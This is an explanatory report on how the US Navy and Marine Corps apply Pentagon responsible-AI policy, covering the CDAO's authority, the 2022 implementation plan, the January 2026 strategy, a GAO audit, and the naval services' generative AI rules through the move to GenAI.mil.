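# How the US Navy and Marine Corps follow Pentagon policy on responsible AI

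## Who makes AI policy for the Navy and Marine Corps

The Department of the Navy (DON) is one of the three military departments of the US Department of Defense (DoD). It contains the Navy and the Marine Corps. Its civilian head, the Secretary of the Navy, works under the authority of the Secretary of Defense. Both services use artificial intelligence (AI). DoD as a whole counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

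The Navy and Marine Corps have to follow DoD's policy on responsible AI, its term for making AI safe, trustworthy and lawful, and they also write their own AI rules. The three parts of Pentagon policy that matter most to them are a 2022 plan for responsible AI, the rules on generative AI (software that produces text, images or code), and a directive on autonomous weapons. The Secretary of Defense redefined "responsible AI" in January 2026. The titles of recent documents use "Department of War", a second name that a 2025 executive order gave DoD.

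A DoD directive normally applies to every "component", DoD's word for the military departments, commands and agencies inside it. The Secretary of the Navy issues instructions that implement the directive in both services, and each service adds its own orders. A lower-level rule can add detail or conditions but can't exempt anyone from a higher-level one. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual*, a July 2026 message, cites rules from all three levels, including a DoD instruction on acquisition, the Navy Secretary's instruction applying the acquisition system to the Department of the Navy, and a Marine Corps order on managing information technology.

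### The Pentagon's AI office

Most DoD-wide AI policy comes from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose abbreviation also refers to the officer who leads it. DoD set up the office's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, in June 2018 under the department's chief information officer. The center's job was to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

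In December 2021, Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, ordered a successor to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) took over in 2022, and Hicks had it report directly to the deputy secretary. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise*, the CDAO absorbed the center, the Defense Digital Service, the office of DoD's chief data officer, and two large software programs, Advana and Maven.

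The CDAO's powers come from its charter, Directive 5105.89, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024). Hicks approved it in November 2024. The charter puts the CDAO in charge of policy on AI assurance (roughly, establishing that an AI system is safe and does its job), including how DoD applies its ethical principles for AI.

The charter gives the CDAO some powers to compel a service. The CDAO can make DoD policy by issuing instructions and directive-type memorandums, and can use them to assign duties to the heads of components. It can also obtain the reports and information it needs. On paper, the charter delegates to the CDAO, within its own field, all the authority that the Secretary of Defense draws from statutes and executive orders, except where the law or an order reserves it to the Secretary.

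The CDAO must go through the secretary of a military department to assign any duty to that department's officials and, as a rule, to communicate with the department. Every instruction must also pass through DoD's formal coordination process before it takes effect.

The CDAO can command only its own deputy, its own acquisition executive and the offices it sets up itself, so it cannot give orders directly to Navy program managers. To require a risk assessment from every Navy program that uses AI, for example, it would have to draft an instruction, take the draft through coordination and assign the duty through the Secretary of the Navy, whose staff would pass it down. The CDAO could then call for the results.

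The CDAO can only advise or assist on many other matters. It advises component heads on acquiring and using data tools, and it advises the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers that reviews military requirements. It gives its view of components' technology budgets to DoD's chief information officer, who certifies them. It must coordinate its guidance on AI in engineering and acquisition with the under secretaries who run those fields. The CDAO chairs a council that can resolve issues over the use of AI, but the CDAO's charter gives it no specific power to withhold a naval program's money or to stop the Navy from fielding a system.

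### The 2025 move and the 2026 renaming

Until August 2025 the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary. That month Steve Feinberg, Hicks's successor, placed it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who is also DoD's chief technology officer. His memo ordering the move gave the under secretary's office 60 days to deliver an AI strategy and 120 days to recommend changes to the CDAO's charter, DefenseScoop reported.

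The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion". It quoted Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, as saying that troops would conclude AI was not a priority. It also cited the precedent of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology and once reported to the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly thought that arrangement had reduced the unit's influence, and Congress later gave its director a direct line to the Secretary of Defense. Feinberg argued that one chief should run AI from the laboratory to the battlefield. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said the change had let the office move faster. Mapes helps to run the office and Shanahan ran its predecessor, so both have a stake in the dispute.

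Duties for the naval services still formally have to go through the Secretary of the Navy, as they did before the move. But the move changed who backs the CDAO in a dispute. A disagreement with a military department may now have to go through the under secretary before it reaches the deputy secretary, although a defense official told DefenseScoop that the change would add no layers of review.

On the other hand, the under secretary is now better able to support the CDAO. The Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), a January memo from the Secretary, made the under secretary DoD's only chief technology officer, responsible for setting technical direction for the whole department. It kept the CDAO under the under secretary and gave the secretaries of the military departments 90 days to brief the under secretary on how they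 organize their innovation work. With that backing, the CDAO could plausibly get more cooperation from the Navy than it would with a higher place on the organization chart but less support.

The January memo also ordered that all DoD charters be revised to match. Under the 2024 text of the CDAO's charter, the officer reports directly to the Secretary of Defense. That is no longer the case, but GAO still cited the charter in October 2026 as the basis of the CDAO's authority over AI policy. The 2024 text also makes the CDAO DoD's chief data officer, but in March 2026 DoD appointed the computer scientist Gavin Kliger to a post with that title, according to PYMNTS's *New Pentagon Data Chief Takes Post During Fight Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026).

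In November 2026, DoD renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term does not change existing AI regulations or mark a new technical milestone, as Vincent (2026) explained in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Programs and partnerships continue under the new name, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

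The office became less transparent. Vincent found that its redesigned website named only two officials, Mapes and the office's head, Cameron Stanley, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven.

### The naval offices

Three offices in the Department of the Navy (DON) share the work on AI. The first is the office of the department's chief data and AI officer, whose abbreviation, DON CDAO, is easily confused with that of the Pentagon office. Stuart Wagner held the post in August 2025, when *Navy CDAO Discusses Upcoming AI, Data Weaponization Strategy* (Collins, 2025) described his plans for a naval AI strategy. Ciro Lopez was the acting officer when the strategy came out in July 2026, as a Navy spokesperson confirmed in DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy*.

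The officer's team wrote the strategy, but Hung Cao, the Acting Secretary of the Navy, signed it, which makes its orders binding on both services. The strategy makes the chief data and AI officer responsible for a department-wide roadmap for data and AI. It also requires an inventory of AI uses and a new "AI War Council", due by the end of December 2026. The council is to rank uses of AI, arrange resources for them, and approve in advance any wartime changes to the rules on sharing and classifying data and deploying AI.

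The Department of the Navy's Chief Information Officer (DON CIO) issues the department's rules on information technology, including generative AI. Barry Tanner had been acting CIO since Jane Rathbun left in 2025, and Cao made him permanent CIO in August 2026. The DON CIO advises the Secretary and oversees a technology portfolio of more than $12 billion, according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Appoints M. Barry Tanner* (2026). The job overlaps with that of the chief data and AI officer. DefenseScoop listed AI adoption across the department first among Tanner's main tasks.

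The Marine Corps has its own AI office. The Deputy Commandant for Information, a three-star general, leads the service on data and AI, and a March 2024 Marine Corps order set up a Service Data Office under the deputy commandant to handle policy, governance and oversight. According to Semper Admin Portal's *SI Overview and Authorities*, a plain-language guide for Marines, the officer in charge is the Commandant's principal adviser on data and AI, has final approval over both within the Corps, publishes yearly plans for each and chairs the AI working group. The order also adopts DoD's ethical principles by name. By December 2026 the office had changed its name to the Chief Data and Super Intelligence Office, following the Pentagon's new terminology.

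A Marine Corps directive of December 2, 2026 illustrates how the layers work together. It divides the Corps' data into 26 domains and puts a named official in charge of each (Harper, 2026, *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship*). Marine programs must connect their data to two platforms, DoD's War Data Platform and the DON's Jupiter. To link its original data directly to any other platform, a program needs a waiver, and the Marine Corps office will set the waiver process.

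### The five principles and six tenets

In February 2020 DoD adopted five AI Ethical Principles, becoming the first military to do so, according to the CDAO's *Responsible AI*. Hicks restated them in a May 2021 memorandum, reproduced in the Naval War College Foundation's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Defines AI Ethical Principles* (2021). The official wording is broad, so a hypothetical naval example follows each principle.

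- Responsible: DoD personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain answerable for the development and use of AI. A watch officer who fires on a contact that software has labeled hostile still answers for the decision.
- Equitable: DoD takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. A tool that ranks sailors for promotion should not mark down a group merely because past boards seldom promoted its members.
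- Traceable: the people who work with an AI system understand the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates. When a program predicts that a destroyer's pump will fail, the engineers aboard should be able to find out what data it used.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life. A mine-hunting program that passed its trials in clear water needs new trials before a crew relies on it in a muddy harbor.
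- Governable: designers build a system so that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences and can switch it off if it misbehaves. An operator should be able to shut down an unmanned patrol boat that starts to leave its assigned area.

None of this sets a threshold, so two commanders could disagree about what "appropriate" judgment requires and both cite the principle. The effect of these words therefore depends largely on who turns them into tests, contract terms and training. Hicks's memorandum began that work by naming six areas for action, which DoD calls tenets.

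DSIAC's *U.S. Department of Defense Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, a notice from a DoD information center, lists six tenets of responsible AI. The first is governance, which covers oversight and accountability. The second is warfighter trust, which depends on training and testing. The third is the AI product and acquisition life cycle. The fourth is requirements validation, which means including responsible AI in the formal statements of what a new system must do. The fifth is a responsible AI ecosystem, DoD's phrase for work with allies, industry and universities, and the sixth is the AI workforce.

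### How the 2022 plan divides the work

In June 2022, Hicks turned the six tenets into a plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. It divides them into 64 tasks, called lines of effort, and assigns each to particular DoD offices or organizations. GAO describes the arrangement as central guidance with decentralized execution. The CDAO leads on policy and guidance and supplies shared tools and training, including a Responsible AI Toolkit that project teams use to work through the risks at each stage of development. Components carry out the lines of effort assigned to them and have to find the money, staff and expertise themselves.

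As a component, the DON first had to name a responsible AI lead. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first lines of effort completed was for components to designate or hire these leads, who support work on the others. Within a year of the plan's approval, the leads also had to report to the CDAO on exemplary uses of AI, best practices, failure modes and ways of reducing risk, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022).

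The reporting duty matters because the CDAO doesn't run naval programs. If a Navy targeting aid fails in trials, the CDAO may well learn of it only when someone in the DON reports it, and the person responsible for doing so works for the DON.

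## The 2022 responsible AI plan and its redefinition in 2026

### The Marine Corps order and plan

The Marine Corps brought the 2022 plan into its own rules with Marine Corps Order 5231.4, *Marine Corps Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). According to the Semper Admin Portal guide, the order adopts DoD's six tenets of responsible AI and its five principles, and makes compliance with them service policy. It also defines seven AI jobs and 14 data jobs. The Corps' official summary, *MCO 5231.4* (2024), presents responsible use as an aid to fighting rather than a limit on it, calling it a possible "force multiplier".

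An AI Working Group coordinates the Marine Corps' decisions on AI policy, resources and ethics. Its charter dates from July 8, 2024, according to the references in the U.S. Marine Corps' *United States Marines Corps Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence Workshop* (2025), and the group must update it every three years. Under a July 2026 message, Marines look to six existing platforms before buying a separate tool and coordinate any new capability through the group, according to Semper Admin Portal's *Enterprise AI, Data, and Software Platforms*.

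Lieutenant General M. G. Carter, then Deputy Commandant for Information, approved the first of the Corps' yearly AI implementation plans, NAVMC 3000.1, on April 23, 2025. It covers fiscal years 2025 to 2030 and sets five goals: tying AI to missions, training a competent workforce, deploying AI at scale, governing it, and building partnerships. The Semper Admin Portal guide's timeline puts the governance milestone first and deployment at scale last. Under the plan, three "digital transformation teams" go to large commands, including Marine Corps Forces Pacific, and each briefs the working group at least once a quarter. All active-duty and reserve Marines must also complete a basic AI course by December 31, 2026.

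The plan repeats DoD's five principles and, as the guide presents it, sets no thresholds for meeting them. The Corps already favored speed. Colin Crosby, who co-wrote the plan as the Marine Corps Service Data Officer, described the approach as "risk-tolerant" in GovCIO Media & Research's *Marine Corps Embraces AI for Battlefield Edge in New Implementation Plan*, months before the Secretary of Defense made the same preference DoD policy.

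The Navy does not appear to have published an equivalent of either document. Its sailors work under DoD policy and DON rules that cover both services. An outsider can therefore compare the Marine Corps with its own written commitments on responsible AI, but the Navy only with those made by DoD and the DON.

### The 2026 audit

GAO published an audit of DoD's responsible AI work on October 14, 2026, after a Senate committee report called for one. Between June 12 and August 14, 2025, GAO surveyed 10 components and asked each about one use of AI. The components were the Navy, Marine Corps, Army, Air Force, Space Force, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, software that carries out tasks with some independence.

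GAO cautioned that ten cases out of at least 378 can't show how common a problem is across DoD. The survey predates the January 2026 strategy, so the answers don't measure that strategy's effects, although GAO updated its case summaries through March 2026. The main answers below come from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Subject | Answers from the 10 components |
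| --- | --- |
| Setting up an oversight body in guidance | 9 had done so or begun |
| Setting up oversight activities in guidance | 7 had taken steps |
| Requirements that match the responsible AI tenets | 4 said their case had none |
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |

Six components had identified risks, which is what teams are supposed to do under the tenets. The four that had found none may be the greater worry, unless their projects had barely started. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

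The answer on requirements is harder to excuse. Contractors build to a system's requirements, and testers test against them. If the requirements for a target-recognition program don't include a way for the operator to switch it off, nobody has to build one or check that it works, and adding it later costs more.

The totals give little information about the naval services. All 10 components, including the Navy and the Marine Corps, had taken at least one step on the governance tenet. Only one component had not begun setting up an oversight body, so at least one of the two naval services had. The totals don't show whether either service gave good answers on requirements and monitoring.

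The Marine Corps told GAO that responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). This gap is serious because many of the uses that could do the most harm, such as targeting and intelligence analysis, run on classified networks. A Marine team working there would have to assess the risks without the CDAO's toolkit or do part of the assessment on an unclassified network, leaving out anything secret.

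### A shortage of central support

The Marine answer depends on the CDAO, which has to supply the tools. A 2023 memo authorized 10 responsible AI positions there, including an AI ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, which Czyz described to NPR as "a very small number of folks". CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office restructured after its 2025 move. Survey respondents had asked for more access to people who know the guidelines.

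The plan was well behind schedule. In April 2026, almost four years after Hicks issued it, CDAO records listed 29 of its 64 lines of effort (45 percent) as incomplete. That count weights every task equally, although naming a responsible AI lead is much easier than building a testing program.

The Responsible AI Working Council, the forum where components are supposed to share problems and solutions, also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny reported that officials from four components told GAO they ran into problems in those months that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work under the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other components while it built its own governance system.

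The Marine Corps approved its implementation plan during the same gap. Its working group had a charter, but the DoD-wide council did not, and still lacked one when GAO reported. GAO warned that the council could lapse again without a charter setting out its duties and how often it meets. The Corps had also defined its AI jobs by March 2024, while an earlier GAO recommendation that the CDAO set a timeline for defining DoD's AI workforce was still open in September 2025. DoD had only partly agreed with that recommendation and said it needed more money to carry it out in full.

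GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with its shortage of responsible AI staff. DoD agreed to both by email. A GAO representative told NPR that DoD had done neither by October 22, and the Pentagon did not answer when NPR asked for a date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out older AI recommendations, so it apparently did not expect agreement alone to be enough.

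### The January 2026 AI strategy

In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which calls for an "AI-first" force in every component and redefines "responsible AI." In the 2022 plan, the term meant putting DoD's ethical principles into practice so that people could trust its systems. GAO summarizes the new meaning as using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy also makes a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it.

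Usage policies are the conditions that an AI company places on its customers. Suppose a company forbids the use of its model to select targets, and the Navy wants to use it that way. Under the 2022 plan, contract negotiators would deal with the company's condition, and responsible AI concerned whether the Navy's finished system would be reliable, governable and so on. Under the strategy, accepting the condition would itself go against responsible AI. To enforce this, Hegseth ordered acquisition officials to put an "any lawful use" term into DoD's contracts for AI services. With that term in a contract, the law and DoD's own policies limit what the Navy may do with a model, rather than the company's usage policy.

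The two meanings can coexist because the 2020 principles govern how DoD builds and uses AI, while the new definition governs the terms on which companies may sell it to DoD. The Navy could buy a model with no restrictions and still test it as thoroughly as the 2022 plan intended. But DoD's own checks matter more once a company can no longer refuse a use, and GAO found those checks understaffed and unfinished.

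Two other parts of the strategy affect the checks directly. The first is a target for DoD to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time for the testing that the "reliable" principle requires. A month may be enough to retest an office assistant, particularly if the testers have kept their questions and scoring from the previous version. It is much less likely to be enough for a model inside a system that advises a ship's crew on which contacts are hostile, because a small change in behavior could matter and realistic trials need ships, crews and time at sea.

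The second is a board that can waive rules that don't come from statute. It could not waive a testing duty that Congress has written into law, but the principles, the tenets and the 2022 plan all rest on memorandums and other DoD documents. Czyz told NPR that the tenets are "a memo, right, at the end of the day". She said DoD had signaled that components should follow them, but that they are not an instruction. Marine Corps Order 5231.4 is more binding on Marines, but it is not a statute either. In principle, then, the board could waive nearly all of this part of naval AI policy.

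The Marine Corps responded to the strategy through its existing Service Data Office, which held a workshop on generative and agentic AI from March 9 to 12, 2026. Its aims included informing the strategy's "pace-setting projects" and Marine policy on compliance, oversight and governance, according to the U.S. Marine Corps slides *USMC Gen and Agentic AI Workshop Day 2* (2026).

### The status of "equitable"

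Of the five principles, "equitable", which concerns unintended bias, conflicts most with Hegseth's new strategy. In it, he rejects diversity, equity and inclusion by name and directs DoD not to use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers.

The two texts would often lead to the same decision. If a model underrates some sailors for promotion because of flaws in old records, it is both biased and inaccurate, and an official following either text would want it fixed. But the texts could lead to different decisions about how to fix it. If a contractor adjusted the model's scores to offset the choices of past promotion boards, one official could see that as the deliberate step against bias that the principle calls for, while another could see it as ideological tuning.

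DoD does not appear to have formally repealed the principle. Nine months after the strategy appeared, GAO still described responsible AI as DoD's approach to implementing its ethical principles. A Secretary of Defense adopted the principles by memorandum, so a later Secretary could withdraw any of them the same way, without Congress. Hegseth directed the CDAO to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, and the CDAO's policy branch told GAO that it planned to write new AI policy or adjust existing policy, so DoD could revise the principle quietly.

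The Marine Corps still lists "equitable" too. Semper Admin Portal listed Order 5231.4 as active in September 2026, and the portal's general guide included all five principles in early December. By then, most mentions of "AI" in the guide had been changed to "SI", for "super intelligence", so someone had edited it recently without removing "equitable". Keeping the word may not have been deliberate, since the guide also still cites President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

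The order's commitment to equitable AI still stands, but a Marine program manager who insists on it can't count on support from superiors, and the CDAO could change the DoD guidance behind it at any time.

### The naval strategy of July 2026

Hung Cao's July 2026 data and AI strategy applies the same preference for speed to the Navy and Marine Corps. The Decoder reported that the strategy took more than a year to develop, with experts from both services. Its headline said the strategy treats slow adoption as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behavior matches what the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth had made the same comparison in January.

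The strategy centers on a five-stage cycle called "Bits2Effects". The services collect data automatically, transmit it, classify it, analyze it and use it in military decisions, then feed the lessons back into the cycle. Cao argued that this would let the department "out-learn and out-fight any adversary".

A cycle like this works only if someone monitors systems after they go into use. If a model on a patrol aircraft keeps mistaking fishing boats for patrol craft, the crews have to record the errors and get the records to the people who can correct the model. Three of GAO's 10 respondents did not know whether their systems would have continuous monitoring. The older policy's responsible AI tenets require monitoring, and the fast learning that Cao wants under the new strategy also depends on it.

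The strategy also delegates decisions about risk to the lowest level. A squadron commander knows the waters, the crew and the mission better than an office in Washington, and can decide in hours. But the commander also needs to know how the system fails, and is most likely to learn that from developers, testers and specialists in responsible AI. Delegation means more people need this advice, but the CDAO's small division can give little of it. The strategy may also conflict with the Marine order, which gives one officer final approval over data and AI for the whole Corps. The two could be reconciled if that officer approves the tools and commanders decide when to use them.

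By contrast, the planned AI War Council and inventory of AI uses move toward central control. The inventory could be more useful for oversight than the council, because nobody can check whether an AI system meets the principles without knowing that it exists. EconoTimes reported that CDAO officials told GAO that DoD's count of 378 uses was probably too low.

As DoD policy, the principles apply to the Navy and Marine Corps however much weight the naval strategy gives them.

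### The dispute over speed and testing

Hegseth argued for speed in a speech at SpaceX in January 2026. He said DoD's "staffing and committee cycles" took months and years, and that in a race with other powers the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", NPR reported. The record of the 2022 plan gives his complaint some support. The process was inefficient, with almost half the plan's tasks unfinished after nearly four years and no meetings of its main council for most of a year.

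Delay can also lead to deaths. A new mine-hunting program should be compared with the divers and older sonar that a crew uses now. Even with known faults, it may be safer than those, in which case waiting for a better version keeps sailors at greater risk.

Critics doubt that DoD has the capacity to find faults in its systems. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the staff cut by about half at the office that oversees operational testing, the realistic trials that show whether a weapon works in the hands of troops. That December GAO reported that DoD's testing policies were "not fully consistent" with leading practices in product development, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). GAO made 13 recommendations. The leading practices were to involve testers early, test repeatedly, use digital models of a system, and collect users' opinions throughout.

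None of these practices requires a long pause before a system enters service. Software companies use them to release products quickly, and a Navy program that brought in testers at the start could find a fault before it became expensive to fix. The 2022 plan was based on a similar expectation that troops would adopt AI faster if they had grounds to trust it. The two sides disagree less about whether speed matters than about what causes delay. Hegseth blames rules and committees. The audit points more to missing people and tools, although GAO did not set out to measure what slows programs down.

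Whether slowness is the greater risk also depends on how the AI is used. A maintenance program that wrongly predicts a pump failure wastes a crew's afternoon, but a targeting aid that mistakes a ferry for a warship may kill people and could widen a war. It is reasonable to call slowness the greater risk in maintenance, but that is much harder to defend as a general rule for a fleet that uses AI for both.

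The two diagnoses have different implications for the Marine team on a classified network. If the team is waiting for an unnecessary approval, the waiver board can help immediately. If it is waiting because it has no tools to assess its system, a waiver would get the system to Marines sooner, but they would know no more about when it fails.

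## Rules for generative AI, from Task Force Lima to GenAI.mil

### Task Force Lima

Almost all sailors and Marines write emails, reports or award citations, while few will work on a targeting aid. Commercial chatbots have been able to help with this writing since late 2022. DoD's response began on August 10, 2023, when Hicks created Task Force Lima inside the CDAO. In her memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she told it to develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor uses of generative AI, including large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It was to speed up promising projects, connect scattered research, work out what DoD had to change in its training and policy, teach responsible use, and coordinate DoD's dealings with companies, universities and allies.

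Task Force Lima could recommend policy but not make it. It passed its lessons to the Responsible AI Working Council. Hicks asked, but did not order, the components to work with the task force and to let their responsible AI leads apply its lessons.

Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo was the task force's mission commander. In the CDAO's launch announcement, he said the services wanted large language models for intelligence, operational planning and business processes, and the task force invited people across DoD to submit ideas. Over 12 months it analyzed hundreds of tasks and sorted them into 15 areas, DefenseScoop reported. The areas included warfighting functions, such as command and control, and management functions, such as finance and human resources.

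The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), published in December, reported that units had found plenty of uses to try, but that even the most advanced pilot projects were short of computing power. The CDAO also blamed purchasing rules designed for hardware and said the process for approving software on military networks could not keep up with the technology. The technical problems it listed included hallucinations (fluent but false statements), security weaknesses and a lack of good ways to test the models.

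The CDAO recommended closing the task force and spreading its remaining work among permanent offices. But it made itself the lead on all eight tasks it listed and gave the military departments a supporting role in only one, which was sharing information about what generative AI can and can't do. A new AI Rapid Capabilities Cell took over the pilots, with $100 million for its first projects and other costs in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*. The Responsible AI Working Council's long gap in meetings began about the same time.

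### The naval memo and DoD's interim guidance

Jane Rathbun, then the DON's acting CIO, issued guidance on September 6, 2023, less than four weeks after Hicks's memo, without waiting for the task force. DoD's interim guidance, the task force's first contribution to policy, followed on October 15.

Rathbun warned that commercial models save every prompt, Federal News Network reported. If a supply officer asked a chatbot about fuel for three destroyers one day and pier space in a foreign port the next, anyone who obtained the stored prompts could work out a plan that neither question stated.

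She therefore advised against operational use of commercial models until officials had identified and approved the necessary security controls. The DON planned to provide access through its Jupiter platform instead.

DoD did not publish its interim guidance, but a CDAO spokesperson summarized it for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance 'delves into the risks' of generative AI*. The guidance and all the later rules mention controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is information that is not secret but that the government must still protect, such as some maintenance records and personnel data.

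| Subject | DON memo, September 2023 | DoD interim guidance, October 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission | Advises against commercial models for operational use until approved controls exist | Advises against outright bans; components document the risks of each use and justify those they accept |
| Inputs | Existing rules on sensitive information apply | No classified information or CUI in public tools; only material cleared for public release |
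| Checking | Users proofread and fact-check; code needs testing away from live systems | Users verify and cross-check all outputs |
| Accountability | An organization's leaders answer for users' violations and for unintended consequences | All personnel answer for outcomes and decisions |
| Labeling | None reported | Encouraged |

The Navy's rules were compatible with DoD's, because DoD encouraged the services to write stricter rules than its own. The two were also similar in practice. Lugo told DefenseScoop that public models were useful for first drafts unrelated to operations, and Rathbun had set roughly the same limit. The Space Force was much stricter. According to Federal News Network, it barred generative AI from any work publication, even if the user entered only public information.

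The difference over accountability probably mattered more to commanders. Under Rathbun's memo, a commander might have to answer for a sailor who pasted a deployment schedule into a chatbot. The commander's easiest protection was to ban chatbots altogether, which DoD was trying to discourage.

### The Marine Corps guidance of December 2024

The CDAO issued a fuller memo on guidelines and guardrails for generative AI in July 2024. The Marine Corps (2024) drew on it for NAVMC 5239.1, guidance that took effect on December 4. Like DoD, the Corps discourages commands from banning generative AI, and its reference list marks Rathbun's memo as "superseded".

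Developers and system owners must make clear to users which systems rely on generative AI, and users must be able to reject the output. Before building a model or further training an existing one, developers set up a process to record the training data's sources and track its versions. They test the system in a controlled environment and keep repeating the tests because the same prompt can produce different answers.

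Users are responsible for what they type in, which carries no expectation of privacy, and for any output they accept. The Corps tells them to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". It also makes them responsible for labeling any document they produce wholly or partly with generative AI, but lets them decide whether to add a citation. The citation policy is hard to enforce because a Marine who omits one can say the situation didn't call for it.

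A Marine who simply uses an approved tool needs no further permission under the guidance. Other activities do need approval or registration:

- A unit that starts a pilot coordinates it with the Service Data Officer and enters it in that office's AI registry.
- Developers working on DoD's networks need approval from an authorizing official, who decides whether a system's security risk is acceptable, before they use government data to create or retrain a model.
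- Anyone running or using a system on a commercial network needs an authority to operate, the formal result of such a decision, and the command has to see that they get it.
- A data steward or the command's chief data officer approves any release of data for use outside DoD's networks.

Commands must also make sure their people use suitable risk assessments, such as the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit. A version for generative AI came out a week after the Marine guidance. It added 33 tools and a screening guide that helps a team decide whether generative AI suits the job, according to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

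The Marine guidance has drafting errors that make it harder to follow. For example, it directs commands to manage AI tools under DoD's five AI Ethical Principles but cites "reference i", which is a cybersecurity instruction in the guidance's reference list.

### From local tools to one platform

By then Marines already had chatbots they could use with CUI. In October 2024 the Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (2024) announced CamoGPT, which the Army had built, and NIPRGPT, which the Air Force had built. CamoGPT ran on both NIPR, DoD's unclassified network, and SIPR, its secret network, while NIPRGPT ran only on NIPR. Marines got both tools from other services rather than through the DON's Jupiter platform.

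By 2025, the DON was building its own generative AI tool, DoN GPT. It ran in Flank Speed, the Navy's Microsoft 365 cloud, at Impact Level 5, a DoD security level for cloud services that hold CUI. By June of that year, the department had finished a 45-day trial and was preparing a second, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside the Navy's strategic pursuit to prototype and deploy genAI at scale*.

Jacob Glassman, an adviser to the Navy's acquisition chief, described asking DoN GPT for a plan to acquire sharks with laser beams on their heads, a joke from an *Austin Powers* film. It produced the plan in about five minutes, with misspellings. This shows only that the tool could imitate the form of an acquisition strategy. Glassman hoped one person using it could do in a week work that had taken three or four program office staff, when the Navy had lost about 10 percent of its civilian workforce.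 The Naval Research Laboratory was working on a useful safeguard, software that would show users the risks of an answer alongside the answer.

DoD then chose one platform for everyone. On December 9, 2025, Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, which offered Google's Gemini and could handle CUI (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

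This time the naval services followed DoD quickly. On January 21, 2026, the Marine Corps message *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (MARADMIN 018/26) made GenAI.mil the Corps' platform for general-purpose generative AI and announced that NIPRGPT was closing.

The DON issued a memo covering both services a week later, on January 28. ExecutiveGov's *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* reported its timetable:

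- Within 15 days, commands had to report every generative AI capability they had or planned, on classified and unclassified systems, to a task force under the DON CIO.
- Within 45 days, the owners of those capabilities would receive notice to start consolidating them.
- By April 30, every DON organization had to move to GenAI.mil.

The reporting requirement covered DoN GPT and any small tool a command had built for itself. The reports gave the DON CIO a count of generative AI tools months before the July strategy required an inventory of all AI uses.

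One platform is easier to secure than a dozen and saves each command from buying its own, but a fault in it affects more people. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reports that users and experts worried about data leaks, tampering with training data, and an apparent lack of rigorous training and evaluation before Hegseth told nearly everyone to use GenAI.mil. Officials also pointed out that the services had already paid for tools designed around military data.

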